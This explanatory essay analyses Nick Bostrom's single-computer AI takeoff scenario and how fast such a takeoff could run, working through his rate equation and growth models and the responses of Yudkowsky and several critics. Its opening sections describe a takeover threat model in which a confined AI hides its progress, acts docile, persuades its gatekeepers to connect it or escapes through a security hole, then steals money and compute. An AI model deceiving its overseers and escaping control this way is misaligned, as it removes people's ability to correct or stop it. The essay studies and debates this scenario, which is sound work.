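# Bostrom's single-computer takeoff scenario and how fast it could run

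## The scenario and where it comes from

The single-computer takeoff scenario is a thought experiment about how one artificial intelligence (AI) program, shut inside an isolated machine, could become far more capable than any human being. Its main source is *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014, when he directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Reduced to its links, the chain runs like this:

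1. A capable system runs on one machine that has no network connection.
2. The system persuades its operator, the person who runs it and controls what it can reach, to connect it to the internet.
3. Through the connection it buys or seizes more compute, meaning computing power, either as hardware or as rented processing time.
4. The extra compute makes it more capable, which helps it to improve its own design and to get hold of still more compute.

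Bostrom did not commit to how long this would take. In the book, a system's capability could double in seconds at one stage, but the whole transition from human level to far beyond it could also take decades or more. The timing matters because a government with thirty years' notice can train specialists and negotiate treaties, while one with an afternoon's notice can use only what it has already prepared.

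### The order of events in the book

Bostrom describes the scenario in chapter 6, under the heading "An AI takeover scenario", and places the large burst of growth earlier than the outline above does. He assumes that the system wants to seize power (he discusses why in the next chapter) and that the world contains no rival of similar ability.

In Bostrom's scenario, researchers first build what he calls a seed AI, a program that can improve its own intelligence, though human programmers do most of this work at first. At some point the program becomes better than they are at designing AI. From then on, each improvement also makes the program better at improving itself, and its capability rises rapidly. By the end of this phase, which Bostrom calls recursive self-improvement, the system is already far more intelligent than all of humanity combined.

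The isolated computer appears only after that, in a phase of covert preparation. Bostrom supposes that the developers may have confined the AI, perhaps as a safety measure. The AI hides its progress and acts docile, then either persuades its gatekeepers to give it internet access or escapes through a security hole. Once it can spread over the internet, it gains hardware and knowledge, and it can earn or steal money to pay for computing power and data. It can also act in the physical world by taking over laboratory robots, paying for services or recruiting people. In the last phase, the AI no longer needs secrecy and pursues its goals openly, in Bostrom's darker versions by killing everyone. That phase follows the takeoff and doesn't affect how fast the takeoff happens.

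In the book, growth comes first, then persuasion, then compute, then more growth. Maciej Cegłowski, a critic of the idea, follows the same order in a talk also called *Superintelligence*. In his version, the machine improves itself until it hits a natural limit, then persuades people to give it factories, custom DNA, or just an internet connection.

The book also gives some support to the other order, in which a system of roughly human ability first persuades people to let it out and then becomes more capable. Bostrom writes that a system with only some of the relevant powers, such as strategic planning and social manipulation, could use them to acquire the rest. He mentions that it could, for example, get human researchers to concentrate on improving it.

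It matters whether the AI's growth in intelligence comes before or after it persuades its operator to help. If the growth comes first, the AI is smarter than all of humanity, and it is hard to see how one person would resist it. But the entire intelligence explosion then has to happen on hardware the developers already owned, which is a lot for a single ordinary computer to support. If the persuasion comes first, the AI can use machines all over the world to grow, but it is only about as clever as another person when it tries to persuade the operator, and people refuse each other all the time. An argument that assumes both an irresistible persuader and unlimited hardware ignores the difficulty in each order.

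Bostrom asked readers not to dwell on such details, which he regarded as unknowable and offered only as illustration. He thought a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any a human can write down, so a human's scenario can show only a minimum for how quickly and efficiently it might succeed. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview from the same year, Bostrom (2014) made the general claim without the details, saying that a superintelligence with no physical means of its own may be able to manipulate people into doing its bidding or giving it access to what it needs. His caution about details is fair for a system that is already superintelligent, but it applies less to any step where the system is still near human level, because human judgement about what would work is of some use there.

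### What counts as a takeoff

In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Bostrom, Fitch quotes the book's working definition of superintelligence, which is in substance an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom does not count programs that play chess or rank search results, because each can beat people at only one thing.

A takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. Bostrom defines its start as the point when a system matches a representative adult who has the information sources and technical aids of a developed country in 2014. He fixes the year so that the baseline does not move as people get better tools. The takeoff ends at what he calls strong superintelligence, a level vastly above humanity's combined intellect as of 2014. Somewhere in between, the system passes the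 crossover, the point after which most of the effort improving it comes from the system itself.

A takeoff ends at a high level of capability, so a machine could outclass any individual scientist alive and still be in the middle of its takeoff. Two people who disagree about how long a takeoff would last may therefore expect the same progress from the machine but define the end of the takeoff differently.

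Bostrom sorts takeoffs into three classes, and he cares about the classes mainly for what each would leave people time to do.

| Class | Length | What people could do in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing beyond simple actions planned in advance |
| Moderate | Months or years | Use the institutions and tools that already exist, with little time to build new ones |
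| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try out different approaches, train experts, negotiate treaties |

Bostrom writes that in a fast takeoff, people might notice nothing unusual until it was too late. A moderate takeoff might stay secret among a small group of insiders, or it might throw labour markets and governments into turmoil. News of a slow takeoff would certainly get out, and most earlier preparations would be obsolete by the time they were needed, because people would have found better solutions.

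Bostrom's boundaries between fast, moderate and slow takeoffs are imprecise. Weeks fall between fast and moderate in this scheme, but one chapter later he counts weeks as fast and "many years" as slow. His diagram of capability against time should also be read loosely. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 reading-group guide to the chapter, he probably meant the shape of the curve as an example, not a prediction.

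The classes also don't specify when a takeoff would start. Bostrom insists that timing and speed are separate questions, since one can think human-level machines are very far off and still expect a fast takeoff once they exist, or expect them soon and a slow one afterward. His own statements about timing have changed considerably. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), he set out a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, based on estimates of the brain's processing power and how long hardware would take to match it. By 2014 his answer to when was "Nobody knows", though he also cited a survey in which the median AI expert gave even odds of human-level machines by the middle of the century.

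He has been more consistent about speed. He told Vice that however long AI took to reach human ability, it would probably move past it quickly. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* quotes an image from the book in which humans are small children playing with a bomb, with "little idea when the detonation will occur". The image fits the distinction between timing and speed, since someone can be ignorant of when a bomb will go off and still know that the explosion will be short.

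### Good, Vinge and the earlier Bostrom

The central idea is half a century older than the book. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow. He also thought that such a machine would probably exist by the end of the twentieth century. None did, which counts against his forecast but not against his argument for an explosion. Good's argument doesn't specify how fast the explosion would be, and it applies equally to a machine that takes ten minutes to design its successor and one that takes ten years.

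The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge added the question of how long a takeoff would last. In a 1993 essay for a NASA symposium, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He expected this event, which he called the Singularity, to happen faster than any earlier technical revolution, and he wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after superhuman intelligence emerged.

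In his first contribution to this debate, a short 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom distinguished three claims within the word "singularity": that technological development will at some point become extremely fast ("Verticality"), that superintelligence will be created, and that nobody can know anything about what comes afterward ("Unpredictability"). Vinge seemed to hold all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. He doubted Unpredictability even if the other two claims were true, because people could predict something about a superintelligence's behavior from the values they gave it. The distinction also made it easier to believe in superintelligence while remaining undecided about the speed, a position that was awkward to express with Vinge's single term.

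Vinge replied that computers can already run simulations faster than brains can, and that the speedup might well look like Verticality to humans. The exchange moved to the Extropians, a mailing list whose members discussed transforming humanity through technology. Finney (1998) quoted Vinge's reply there and defended it, adding that machine simulations would also be larger and more detailed than anything a human mind can manage. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Max More, a philosopher, had both objected to Vinge's timing.

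On 16 September 1998 Vinge wrote to the list that there might be no singularity, none that anyone would recognise, a hard takeoff, or a soft takeoff. He did not say how long either kind of takeoff would last, although Hanson, summarising him the same year, gave a soft takeoff about a century. Vinge then ranked the outcomes by likelihood, while remarking that it was foolish to bet. He ranked first a very hard takeoff from "fine-grained" distributed systems (roughly, great numbers of small processors working together). His second was a future in which programmers never learn to manage complexity and so no singularity happens. He ranked two routes equal third, one through computers that amplify human intelligence and a "very gentle" one in which society and its machines grow into something like a single organism.

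Vinge saw a "high possibility of a hard takeoff" for AI proper. But he thought the most likely hard takeoff would begin in a system that was distributed from the start, with no locked room and no operator to persuade. The fast takeoff and the isolated computer are separate ideas, so evidence against a takeoff starting on an isolated computer is not necessarily evidence against a fast one.

Eleven years later, Bostrom (2009) estimated how long the process could take. His short essay *Superintelligence*, which shares its title with his later book, answered a question from the website Edge about what would change everything. In the scenario he described, a seed AI creates a smarter version of itself, that version does the same, and each cycle is quicker than the last. Radical superintelligence then arrives within "some very short period of time — weeks, hours". He offered this as one type of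 scenario and left room for a transition that was "more gradual and multi-polar", with no single system racing ahead. He was far less definite about when human-level AI would arrive. It might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries, and he thought people should give each of these some real credence.

The 2009 essay lists persuading and manipulating among the things a superintelligence would be extremely good at, and the confined system in the book relies on that ability. The essay does not include an isolated computer.

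### Where the seconds and the decades come from

The range from seconds to decades joins two statements in chapter 4 of the book, and they measure different things.

Bostrom writes that after the crossover, a system's doubling time, the time its capability takes to double, could be extremely short, "mere seconds in some scenarios", if growth runs at electronic speed. Such growth could come from improving its algorithms, absorbing material people have already written, or spreading onto existing computers. Growth that has to wait for new chips or factories would be slower.

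A whole takeoff would require many doublings. Ten doublings multiply capability about a thousandfold, and twenty about a millionfold. If nothing slowed them down, twenty doublings at five seconds each would take 100 seconds, so a doubling time of seconds could produce a takeoff of minutes, the short end of the range Bostrom calls fast. Most of the dispute is about whether anything would slow the doublings down.

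The figure of decades comes from Bostrom's definition of a slow takeoff, which covers decades or centuries. He wrote that he could not exclude a takeoff of that length, but he did not predict one.

A decade contains about 315 million seconds, so the range covers more than eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten). It cannot serve as a forecast, because hardly any outcome would prove it wrong. The range is that wide because Bostrom was very uncertain, and he was open about the reason. He treats the speed of a takeoff as the effort that goes into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement, and he wrote that the resistance around human level was "not yet well characterized".

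Bostrom did, however, write near the start of chapter 4 that "if and when a takeoff occurs, it will likely be explosive". At the end of the chapter he judged a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, without giving probabilities. His fast and moderate classes together cover everything from minutes to years, so someone who expects a takeoff to last an afternoon and someone who expects it to last eighteen months can both cite him.

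## Why Bostrom thinks growth could be very fast

Bostrom concedes, before making his case, that history gives no support for a takeoff lasting hours. The nearest parallels are the Agricultural Revolution, which took centuries to millennia, and the Industrial Revolution, which took decades to centuries. He puts the base rate for changes as large and fast as this takeoff at zero. In an endnote, he mentions the closest thing to an exception, a nuclear war, which could end the existing world order in minutes or hours. But a war only has to destroy things, so it is weak evidence about how quickly anyone could build them.

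Bostrom has no precedent to cite, so he argues from mechanism. In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, he asks what determines how fast a system improves and whether those factors would change once the system reached human level.

### The rate equation

He starts from one relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by quality, so that an hour from a good engineer counts for more than one from a poor engineer. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or how much of that effort a given gain requires. Growth is fast when the effort is large, the resistance is low, or both.

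Nobody has units for any of these quantities, and Bostrom calls the expression "merely qualitative" until somebody supplies them. The equation is close to a definition. If you knew the effort and the resulting improvement, you would calculate the recalcitrance by division, so no observation could show that the equation is false. It is useful because it splits a vague question into two that people can argue about: whether effort would rise during a takeoff and whether recalcitrance would fall.

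Resistance usually rises because people make the easy improvements first, but Bostrom gives the jigsaw puzzle as a counterexample. The corners and edges are quick to place, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are quick again because few places are left for them.

Bostrom thinks recalcitrance is high for most ways of raising intelligence that do not involve machines, but he expects it to be lower for software. Better food helps only people who were badly fed. Genetic selection has no effect until the children grow up. People put a vast amount of effort into reforming organizations, yet humanity's total capacity improves by perhaps a couple of percent a year.

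### Why improvement might get easier near human level

Bostrom considers it very unsafe to assume that the step from human to superhuman ability must be harder than the step up to human ability. His clearest example is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and running the result as a program. The first emulation might need hundreds of scanning machines, but once it runs, improving it is mostly a matter of editing code. Programmers could add neurons to one region of the cortex, for instance, and see what happens. Bostrom expects improvement to become harder again after the programmers have removed the obvious inefficiencies.

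For other kinds of AI, he gives three reasons why better algorithms might produce a sudden rise:

- One missing insight might hold everything up. When somebody finds it, the system could jump from below human level to far above it.
- A program might contain both specialized techniques and a general reasoner. The reasoner could improve for years without any visible effect, because the specialized techniques still gave better answers. Once it overtook them, the whole program would start improving at the reasoner's pace.
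- People may misjudge the scale. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Bostrom quotes, argues that a "village idiot" and Einstein look far apart to us but sit close together on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees. A machine could seem stupid for decades and then cross the gap in about a month.

Improvement actually becomes easier only in the case of the missing insight. In the other two cases the machine, or the important part of it, was improving steadily and people were measuring it badly. They could still get a nasty surprise. But we can infer little about the distance from Einstein to strong superintelligence from the short distance between village idiot and Einstein, and Bostrom's takeoff includes both. One could also make the missing-insight argument about any stalled technology. Bostrom himself concludes that the difficulty of improving the algorithms is hard to predict.

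Bostrom relies more on overhangs. An overhang is an existing stock of something useful that a new system could start using at once.

**Hardware overhang** means that when someone first writes human-level software, there may already be enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. More computers allow more copies, and faster computers let each copy think faster. Doubling the spending buys roughly twice as many machines, and cloud services remove the wait for delivery. Bostrom also mentions botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and cites a 2006 study of them in an endnote. How much extra computing power money can add, relative to what the system already has, depends on whether it started on a PC or a supercomputer. Custom chips might add another one or two orders of magnitude, and Bostrom cites a climate-modeling study in which they cut costs by a factor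 of 24 to 34. New factories normally take years to build, so growth within days would have to rely on existing machines.

**Content overhang** concerns what a system knows rather than how well it reasons. Bostrom imagines a machine that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding but as fast as TextRunner, a University of Washington program that extracted facts from 500 million web pages. It thinks much faster than an adult but knows much less, so it might be at about human level overall. Within a few weeks it has read everything in the Library of Congress, and Bostrom then counts it as at least weakly superintelligent.

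As Bostrom says, the example works only if the machine reaches human level before it does the reading. Large language models instead become capable by learning from an enormous amount of web text during training. A later system might get more out of the same text, but most of this overhang has already been used.

**Algorithm overhang** would be a stock of improvements that people had designed but could not yet use. Bostrom thinks it is less likely than the other two. In endnote 17, he suggests that quantum computers might run algorithms that nobody can run now. He also mentions neural networks, which researchers shelved because they needed too much computation and returned to when graphics processors made them practical.

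An AI on an isolated computer can't use the hardware overhang, and it can't use most of the content overhang unless the developers have put a large library on the disk. Until the operator connects the machine, the AI can grow mainly through better algorithms, the source of growth Bostrom finds hardest to predict. His takeover scenario, in which the intelligence explosion comes before the escape, therefore depends heavily on those algorithms.

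### Who does the improving

Bostrom is more confident that effort would rise. He divides optimization power into three parts, according to who supplies it:

O = O(system) + O(project) + O(world)

Here O(project) is the work of the team building the system, and O(world) is the part of everyone else's work that helps improve it, such as better chips. When a takeoff begins, people still supply most of the effort, and Bostrom expects them to supply more as the results become impressive. Researchers would work harder, and the project would hire more people and buy more compute.

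After the crossover, the system supplies more effort than the project and the world combined, so any gain in its capability increases the effort going into its next gain. This feedback is the core of Bostrom's argument. Because of it, he thinks a fast takeoff is possible even if recalcitrance stays constant or rises moderately.

Bostrom makes two points in his endnotes that make the crossover less demanding than it sounds. The ability that counts is design work, so a system could pass the crossover while remaining poor at many other things, including persuasion. And a project that works in complete isolation gets almost nothing from O(world), so its AI only has to outdo the project's own staff. But a small team with no outside help will probably also be slow to get the system that far. Bostrom gives no figure for how capable a system must be to reach the crossover, and the required level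 would be very different for a team of nine and a company of thousands.

### The two models in Box 4

Bostrom puts the argument into mathematics in a part of the chapter called Box 4. Write I for the system's intelligence, O for optimization power, R for recalcitrance and dI/dt for the rate at which I changes over time. The rate equation becomes:

dI/dt = O / R

In the simpler model, R is constant, all the effort comes from the system, and the system spends all its intelligence on improving itself. With suitable units, O = I, so:

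dI/dt = I / R

The solution is exponential growth, I(t) = I(0) × e^(t/R), and each doubling takes R × ln 2, or about 0.69R. A thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings, takes 50 seconds if each doubling takes five seconds and 30 years if each takes three years. Even if growth would be exponential, we therefore can't estimate how long a takeoff would last without a value for R, which Bostrom does not offer.

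In the other model, recalcitrance falls as the system improves. Bostrom begins before the crossover, with people supplying a constant effort c and the system doubling its capability every 18 months. He chose that figure as roughly in line with Moore's law (the historical tendency of computing power per dollar to double every 18 months or so) combined with progress in software. If constant effort produces exponential growth, resistance must be falling as 1/I:

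dI/dt = c / (1/I) = cI

The doubling time is now ln 2 / c. Setting it to 18 months makes c about 0.0385 per month.

The crossover comes when the system's own effort equals the outside effort, at I = c. Total effort has then doubled, and from there it keeps rising with I:

dI/dt = (c + I) / (1/I) = (c + I)I

To solve this, put everything containing I on one side and split the fraction:

1 / [I(c + I)] = (1/c) × [1/I − 1/(c + I)]

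Integrating from the crossover, where t = 0 and I = c, gives:

ln[2I / (c + I)] = ct

and therefore:

I(t) = c × e^(ct) / (2 − e^(ct))

Because e^(ct) doubles every 18 months, it equals 2^(t/18) with t in months. The capability reaches 2c after 7.5 months, when e^(ct) = 4/3. The next three doublings take about 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months, and the tenth takes less than a day. The capability has grown a thousandfold just under 18 months after the crossover. At exactly 18 months the denominator is zero and the formula gives infinity. Bostrom points out that a real machine would reach physical limits first.

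Under Bostrom's classification, this is a moderate takeoff. It lasts a year and a half from the crossover, plus the time from human level to the crossover. The doubling time drops below five seconds only after 23 doublings, when the system is about eight million times as capable as it was at the crossover. The model therefore doesn't show that a takeoff would take minutes.

The scenario is frightening because people who used the first year to judge how long they had left would be badly wrong. After 17 months, the system has improved about 25-fold, and nearly all the rest of the growth happens in the one month that remains.

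### Which assumptions do the work

In the second model, Bostrom assumes that design effort rises in step with capability, that the system uses all its ability to improve itself, and that no step has to wait for an experiment or a delivery. These assumptions are generous, but the most important assumption is that recalcitrance, the effort needed for the next unit of improvement, halves each time the system's capability doubles.

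Moore's law only partly supports this. The chip industry kept pace with it by using more and more money and engineers, so progress per unit of effort was slower than Moore's law. Bostrom acknowledges this in an endnote and argues that an 18-month doubling per unit of input is more plausible historically once software is included.

Changing only the recalcitrance in the model gives very different answers. Each row below starts at the crossover with the same effort and the same initial recalcitrance. The first row uses Bostrom's recalcitrance, 1/I. The second replaces it with 1/c, which is constant, and the third with I/c², which grows with I.

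| Recalcitrance after the crossover | First doubling | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Halves each time capability doubles | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13.5 years |
| Doubles each time capability doubles | 15 months | About 2,150 years |

The first doublings look much alike across the rows, so someone who watched a real system take a year to double could not easily tell which row it was in. The thousandfold gain might be months or two thousand years away.

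Bostrom offers both models "for illustration only" and draws a narrower conclusion, that feedback around the crossover tends strongly to make a takeoff faster than it would otherwise be. This conclusion holds up. In his example, a thousandfold gain would take 15 years with outside effort alone, and the feedback cuts this to 18 months. But a takeoff could still be slow with the feedback if it would have been very slow without it.

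### What supports "seconds"

Bostrom mentions a doubling time of "mere seconds" in the chapter's main text but does not derive it from either model. Endnote 17, attached to that sentence, is about algorithm overhang and contains no time estimate.

Bostrom's reason is the speed of electronics. In chapter 3, he explains that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times as fast. If a whole cycle of design work ran faster than a human team by the same factor, a year of work would take about three seconds.

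But clock speed is a poor guide to how fast a machine thinks. A brain performs a huge number of operations in parallel at each slow step, and Bostrom wrote in 2014 that its total computing power still compared favorably with that of digital computers. Only the best supercomputers were reaching the range of plausible estimates of a brain's computing power. A human-level program that used all the power of one ordinary machine might think no faster than a person, and would then make its first improvements at a person's pace.

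A hardware overhang also runs out. If the available machines amount to a thousand times the system's original hardware, they allow about ten doublings, and after that someone has to build more. A system could double in seconds for a while and then slow down. Whether it had become superintelligent by then would depend on how much capability it had gained from the existing machines.

Bostrom does not exclude a slow takeoff, for similar reasons. Nobody knows how hard it would be to improve the software of a human-level system. The first such system might also come from a large project using supercomputers that would be expensive to multiply, and Moore's law might have ended by then. In endnote 25 he adds that there might be no takeoff at all. He considers superintelligence technically feasible, so he thinks the likely reason would be an intervening event such as an existential catastrophe. He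 also thinks a slower takeoff would be more likely if superintelligence came from something other than AI or brain emulation.

### Yudkowsky on reinvested intelligence

Bostrom's models rely on guesses about recalcitrance. Yudkowsky (2013) looked for evidence about it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, though he described it as the return on cognitive reinvestment. A mind can use its intelligence to get more compute, faster computers or better algorithms, each of which makes it more intelligent. He asked whether these gains are large enough to keep the process going.

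Bostrom illustrates how fast growth could be with the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms, is above one, and dies out if k is below one. Fermi's k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The doubling was this slow because the reaction depended on the 0.6 percent of neutrons that come out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

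Yudkowsky says he does not mean the uranium example as an argument by analogy, and it proves nothing about minds. The arithmetic is still helpful because it separates the gain from each round of self-improvement from the time each round takes. Even a tiny improvement per round would produce an explosion if a round took seconds, while a large one would produce slow growth if every round had to wait for a chip factory.

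He describes three possible outcomes. If each further gain takes exponentially more effort, self-improvement fizzles out. If the return is slightly better than break-even, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. He attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson, who predicted that the world economy's doubling time would be between a month and a year. If the return is large and comes quickly, a single AI gets ahead of everyone else by rewriting its own software and by buying or stealing existing hardware. Yudkowsky argues for this last outcome.

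Bostrom draws part of his evidence from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so later gains in intelligence do not seem to have needed exponentially more selection. Humans have about four times the cortex of a chimpanzee and, in his judgement, get much more than four times as much done with it. This counts against the idea that returns on intelligence always fall sharply. It is only indirect evidence about machines, because evolution works differently from engineering and much of what humans can do comes from knowledge that many people built up over generations.

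He also argues that reinvestment could do more than it has in the past, because an AI could use the gains from its inventions to make its own mind bigger or faster. People invented agriculture, science and computers, but they could not use the gains to improve their brains in this way.

Some of Bostrom's most relevant evidence for a machine with fixed hardware comes from chess programs. Deep Blue had a chess rating of around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion floating-point operations a second. Deep Rybka 3, a later program, reached 3,202 on an ordinary processor with about a fifth of that speed. A player rated 500 points higher should score about 95 percent against the weaker player. The comparison is rough, partly because Deep Blue's speed figure leaves out its special chess chips. Still, software alone can clearly produce large gains, at least in a narrow field where anyone can check whether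 a change helped. Human programmers needed years to find those gains, so the example doesn't show how fast a machine would find them.

To show why feedback should shorten that time, Yudkowsky imagines that the researchers who design computer chips are themselves programs running on those chips. The first doubling of chip speed takes 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months, the one after that takes four and a half, and the total time for all the doublings converges on 36 months. The figure is only an illustration. Human engineers have kept Moore's law going without their brains getting faster, so he argues that faster engineers should beat it unless chips suddenly become much harder to design just as the machines take over.

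He also considers minds that run a million times as fast as ours. They would experience a year every 31 seconds, and he argues that it would be strange to predict that they would still need 18 months for their next chip. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that they would need only seconds. Chip designers also wait for factories and test results, and thinking faster doesn't shorten physical steps such as heating a furnace. The series converges on 36 months only if those waits shrink along with the thinking time. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the speed of tools and sensors matters too, and his case for a fast explosion avoids the problem by starting with software and existing hardware.

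Some of his evidence suggests slower growth. When a chess program stays the same, exponentially more computing power gives only steady gains in rating. The world's output of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, while progress in many fields seems to continue at a constant rate. He agrees that those figures are discouraging, but he suspects that the social organization of science wastes the extra researchers' effort, a problem that a single AI might not have. He concludes that no single law covers all these cases and treats the size of the return as an open problem.

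### What Bostrom has said since

Bostrom still talks about very rapid change, though he usually doesn't say how long the takeoff itself would last. In *Deep Utopia with Nick Bostrom*, a BCG Henderson Institute podcast episode about his later book on what happens if AI goes well, he mentions scenarios in which "maybe the economy would be doubling every few months". When he wrote *Superintelligence*, the world economy was growing by about 4 percent a year, a rate that doubles it roughly every 18 years. If it doubled every three months, it would grow a thousandfold in two and a half years. An economy includes mines and factories as well as software, so an AI could improve much faster than the economy grew.

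In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive, but he does not estimate how long a takeoff would last. He treats the launch as a single event for simplicity, though he acknowledges in a footnote that superintelligence could instead arrive more continuously, through small advances spread across many deployments. The paper does not use the scenario of a single program escaping from one machine.

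In the paper, Bostrom advises moving quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), then being ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months after researchers can study the real system. This plan requires that people can hold a system at that stage. If a system passed the crossover by itself and started doubling in seconds, the pause would have to come earlier, or the developers would have to withhold the hardware and permissions it needed to improve itself.

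Bostrom still includes overhangs in his argument, but now as something that bad policy could create. He warns that if governments paused AI development while chips and algorithms kept improving, the end of the pause could bring explosive advances, which would be riskier than if AI had progressed steadily. In the most extreme case he considers, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer-grade hardware, which is close to the starting point of the single-computer scenario.

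## Why critics expect years or decades

Some critics of Bostrom's fast takeoff think machine intelligence will improve slowly no matter who works on it. Others accept that the world could change very quickly once machines do most of its thinking, but doubt that one project, let alone one computer, could get far ahead of everyone else. Robin Hanson, the economist who disputed Vinge's timing in 1998, expects the world economy to grow rapidly but rejects the single-computer scenario. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he predicts a break with the past more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Objections like his don't address worries about rapid change in general.

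### Do the improvements get harder?

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Hanson thought people imagined an intelligence explosion in which an engineer redesigns itself to be 1 percent smarter, uses the extra intelligence to do the next redesign faster, and so on to infinity. This works only if each further 1 percent is equally hard to gain. Hanson thought it would get harder, because engineers make the easy improvements first. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and further schooling eventually adds less. Average IQ scores rose a lot over the twentieth century, but they rose steadily. Computers made engineers more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the engineers' design tasks got harder at the same time.

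Hal Finney answered on the Extropians list that computers might not yet have done enough of the world's thinking to make a difference. If their total power grew to thousands and then millions of times that of all human brains, the ability to solve problems might grow in proportion. Hanson replied that if computing power kept growing at its current rate, it would double perhaps every two years, so a thousandfold gain would take 20 years. But this assumes the rate would stay the same after machines took over computer design, which people like Yudkowsky deny.

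In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, compares research to fishing in a deep pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and the wait between catches grows. He cites drug research in the United States, where a billion dollars (adjusted for inflation) produced over 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries also raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. He argues that machines would have the same trouble as people, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who does the research. Even a small decline in research productivity would greatly slow progress over many rounds of self-improvement.

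That is true, but the gains from each round compound too, and the outcome depends on which compounds faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) turns this into an exact condition. In its model, the growth rate of AI technology is:

growth rate = δ × R^λ / A^β

A is the level of the technology, R is research capacity and δ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. Suppose R rises by ε percent whenever A rises by 1 percent. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λε − β), so growth accelerates if λε/β is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The explosion can still happen even if ideas get harder to find at every step, as long as research capacity rises fast enough to compensate.

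Thorstad's favorite example, Moore's law, shows how that could work. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort behind each doubling of chip capacity rose 18-fold. At one doubling every two years, capacity itself grew roughly 3 million-fold over the same period. If the chip designers had been programs running on those chips, as in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, their speed would have grown far more than the difficulty of their work. This comparison leaves out the factories, and AI software may not behave like chips. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that good estimates of research returns at the frontier of AI are hard to get. Still, sceptics need to show more than that the work gets harder.

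### How much intelligence does a better computer buy?

Thorstad also doubts that a faster chip makes a designer proportionally smarter. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponentially more computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. If intelligence works the same way, hardware would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

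Yudkowsky concedes the chess figures, but chess ratings are an awkward measure for this purpose. On the standard scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 points means 100 to 1. A program that gains rating points at a steady pace therefore improves its odds of winning exponentially. Thorstad challenges advocates of the explosion to name a measure that shows exponential improvement. The odds of winning at chess are such a measure, although few people would accept them as a measure of general intelligence.

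Thorstad and Bostrom's disagreement about history also depends on how capability is measured. Bostrom's faster model assumes that capability doubles every 18 months under constant effort. Thorstad correctly points out that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant, but it doesn't follow, as he concludes, that recalcitrance was rising. Recalcitrance is the effort required for one more *unit* of capability, while the 18-fold increase is in the effort for one more *doubling*. A doubling in 2014 added about 3 million times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971, so the effort per added transistor had fallen more than a hundred-thousandfold. Thorstad's conclusion holds only if capability grows with the number of doublings rather than the number of transistors. His evidence from chess and weather forecasting supports that, but it covers only a few narrow tasks.

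A project can also get around the problem by spending extra computing power on more copies of an AI researcher instead of one cleverer researcher. A thousand copies of a competent engineer may be no more intelligent than one, but they get more done, even if they duplicate some of each other's work. An AI confined to one computer has much less use for this approach because it can run more copies of itself only by making its software more efficient.

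### Waiting for the slowest part

The philosopher Max More, who also replied to Vinge in 1998, had no doubt that machines would reach human level, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly. Even a human-level mind running at enormous speed would have to do experiments, wait for the results and get slower minds to cooperate. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize around the machines. More predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which enormous gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

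He also observed that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to make anybody much smarter. The usual argument that an AI would do better is that a program can edit and copy itself, which scientists can't do. That seems a good reason to expect faster progress, though it doesn't establish how much faster.

James Fodor, a later critic of Bostrom's book, wrote that scientific and engineering projects "simply do not work over timescales that short", meaning hours or days. People have to do the research at a human pace until a machine matches them, so he thinks it absurd to expect a system to go from clearly below human level to clearly above it in a few days. This is persuasive about the approach to human level. But Bostrom's takeoff starts at human level, when machines can begin to take over the research, and Fodor's examples from the history of science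 don't show how fast machines would do it.

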